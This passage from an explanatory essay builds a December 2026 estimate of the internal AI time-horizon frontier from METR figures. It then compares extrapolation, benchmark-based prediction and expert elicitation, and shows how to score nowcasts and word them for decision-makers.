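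### An estimate for December 5, 2026

The newest time horizons for public models come from Kinniment and colleagues' November 20 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. These figures are rounded and second-hand, so the estimate below needs wide ranges.

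It makes these assumptions:

- A working week is 40 hours, and the true horizon has an 80% chance of being within a factor of two of that.
- GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and newer models such as Mythos 5.2 have since added one month of progress to the public frontier, with a range of zero to two.
- The elicitation and cheating corrections are the same as in March.
- The internal lead has a 25% chance of being one month, a 50% chance of being three and a 25% chance of being seven. The longer leads get more weight than in March because Anthropic is holding back its latest model and insiders describe other delays.

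| Step | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's figure, as Faisal reports it | 40 hours | 20 to 80 hours |
| After adding progress since September | 49 hours | 24 to 100 hours |
| After correcting for elicitation and cheating (public frontier) | 60 hours | 27 to 134 hours |
| After adding the internal lead (internal frontier) | 114 hours | 45 to 321 hours |

So the best estimate is that the strongest unreleased models succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly three weeks of work, with a range of roughly one to eight weeks.

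Two rough checks give no reason to raise the estimate. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, with a 105-day doubling time, gives 75 hours for a public model released in early November, which is above the table's 49 hours but within the range. Starting instead from 7 hours 38 minutes, METR's figure after adjusting for errors in the human times, gives 48 hours. OpenAI's internal results for October also point to the lower part of the range. Converted to newcomers' time, they implied a horizon of 15 to 54 hours on its researchers' own tasks.

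The estimate applies only to well-specified software work that a program can check. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests but said that much more work is needed, according to Newsroom America. The figure for work that needs judgement is probably lower, but estimators cannot yet say by how much.

### Other ways to get a number

Simple trend extrapolation needs only an old measurement and a doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on METR's January suite. Extending that by ten months gives these predictions for September 2026:

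| Doubling time | Period behind the trend | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 onwards | 16 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 onwards | 27 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 onwards | 57 hours |

The reported 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra falls between the last two. The long-run trend used the most years of data but was the least accurate, because progress had sped up. METR has also added longer tasks since January, which could explain part of the difference. Extrapolation works well over a few months, but over a year the choice of trend can change the estimate more than threefold.

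Another approach is to predict a model's time horizon from its scores on other benchmarks, which are often available on the day of release. Three outsiders did this for Mythos Preview before METR published its result:

- Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted 16 hours. He compared the capability scores of 19 models with their METR horizons, and based the prediction on 14 reasoning models.
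- Todd predicted about 40 hours from the relationship between METR's horizons and Anthropic's index. He also predicted 6 hours at 80% reliability.
- *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* arrived at 87 hours by assuming that the model represented 8.6 months of normal progress.

The third estimate depends on which description of the jump one uses. The same post also says that an 8-point gain used to take about six months. With its three-month doubling time, six months of progress would give 48 hours instead of 87.

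Donahue's line, fitted to 14 points, explains 97.7% of the variation in METR's horizons, but a close fit does not guarantee an accurate prediction. According to the news site Aigazine, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict a horizon of 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5, with a fit that explained 92% of the variation. METR measured 4.8 hours on its original suite. When the horizons in a dataset range from minutes to hours, a line can explain nearly all of the variation and still be wrong by a factor of two for any one model.

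Experts can take into account information that no formula uses. In formal expert elicitation, an organiser asks each person separately for a low, middle and high value, shares everyone's reasons, then lets them revise their answers. For time horizons, the organiser should average the answers on a log scale, where each doubling counts equally. The three predictions for Mythos Preview average 38 hours that way, compared with 48 in a simple average, because the largest number counts for less. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the experts share, and two of those predictions used Anthropic's index, so an error in the index would affect both.

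The long-run trend suggested a record of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. In her January forecast, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Her adjustment was in the right direction but too small, since the reported working week had already reached the top of that range by November.

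Forecasting tournaments collect predictions from many people and score them once the answers are known. Scoring gives forecasters a reason to be careful and, over time, shows which of them to trust. But a question about the internal frontier may never have a public answer, so organisers can instead ask about something that will be published, such as METR's time horizon for the best model released before a given date. They also need to remove old forecasts, which partly explain why Metaculus was so inaccurate on the Riemann hypothesis.

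For most purposes, a simulation is the best way to produce the final number, because anyone can inspect and change its inputs. Expert judgment and forecasting tournaments are most useful for the inputs with the least data, such as how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones.

### Scoring a nowcast later

Before publishing a nowcast, an estimator should decide how to score it and write down the date it applies to, the success rate, the source they will check it against and the exact version of the test. The version matters because a new suite can change a model's measured horizon, as METR's did in January. Some nowcasts will never have a clear answer, and the estimator should report how many.

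One simple check is to count how often the truth falls inside the range, which should be about 80% of the time for 80% ranges. But this takes many nowcasts, and an estimator could pass by mixing absurdly wide ranges with uselessly narrow ones.

A proper scoring rule solves this problem, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Fithian used several such rules to compare his time-horizon estimates with METR's, and his did better at predicting results left out of the fit. For an 80% range, one such rule is:

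score = width of range + 10 × distance by which the truth falls outside it

Lower scores are better. Suppose that METR eventually established Mythos Preview's true horizon in March as 30 hours. Measured in doublings, three hypothetical nowcasts would score as follows:

| 80% range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 61 hours | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 18 to 24 hours | 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
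| 1 to 500 hours | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |

The narrow range misses the true value by only six hours but still scores worse than the first range. The widest range contains the true value but is so uninformative that it scores worst.

If the only result is a lower bound, the estimator can score the probability that the nowcast gave to exceeding it. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the horizon exceeded the bound and 0 if it didn't. The March nowcast gave 64% to a horizon of 16 hours or more, so if the true horizon was above 16, its score would be (1 − 0.64)², or 0.13. A forecast of 90% would score 0.01, and one of 30% would score 0.49. This method rewards forecasters for expecting a long horizon but doesn't show whether 20 or 49 hours was the better guess.

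### Wording the result for a decision-maker

A decision-maker may read only one sentence of an estimate, so that sentence has to include the estimate's main limits. METR's summary of its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example. It gives the range first (75 to 350 minutes), then the point estimate (162 minutes), and adds that the result was on trend.

A bad summary of the December estimate would be:

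> The best AI can now work on its own for 114 hours.

This confuses the length of a task for people with the time an AI spends working. It leaves out the date, the type of work and the success rate. The figure of 114 also looks far more exact than it is, and an author of METR's original study has warned that many people already overstate the precision of its time horizons (METR published the warning in January). A better version would be:

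On December 5, 2026, the strongest AI system at any company probably had an even chance of completing a well-defined software task that would take a skilled newcomer about three weeks. There is an 80% chance that the true figure is between one and eight weeks. The estimate assumes that companies' internal models are one to seven months ahead of their public ones. Testing on more tasks that take longer than a week would narrow the range most.

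When a decision depends on whether AI has passed a particular level, the probability that it has is more useful than a median. On the same assumptions, there is about a 92% chance that the internal frontier is above one working week and about a 33% chance that it is above four working weeks.

How high that chance must be before a regulator should act depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If failing to act in time would do ten times as much harm as acting needlessly, the regulator should act once the chance exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. A rule meant for systems with a four-week horizon would then already be worth applying, although the median estimate is only three weeks.
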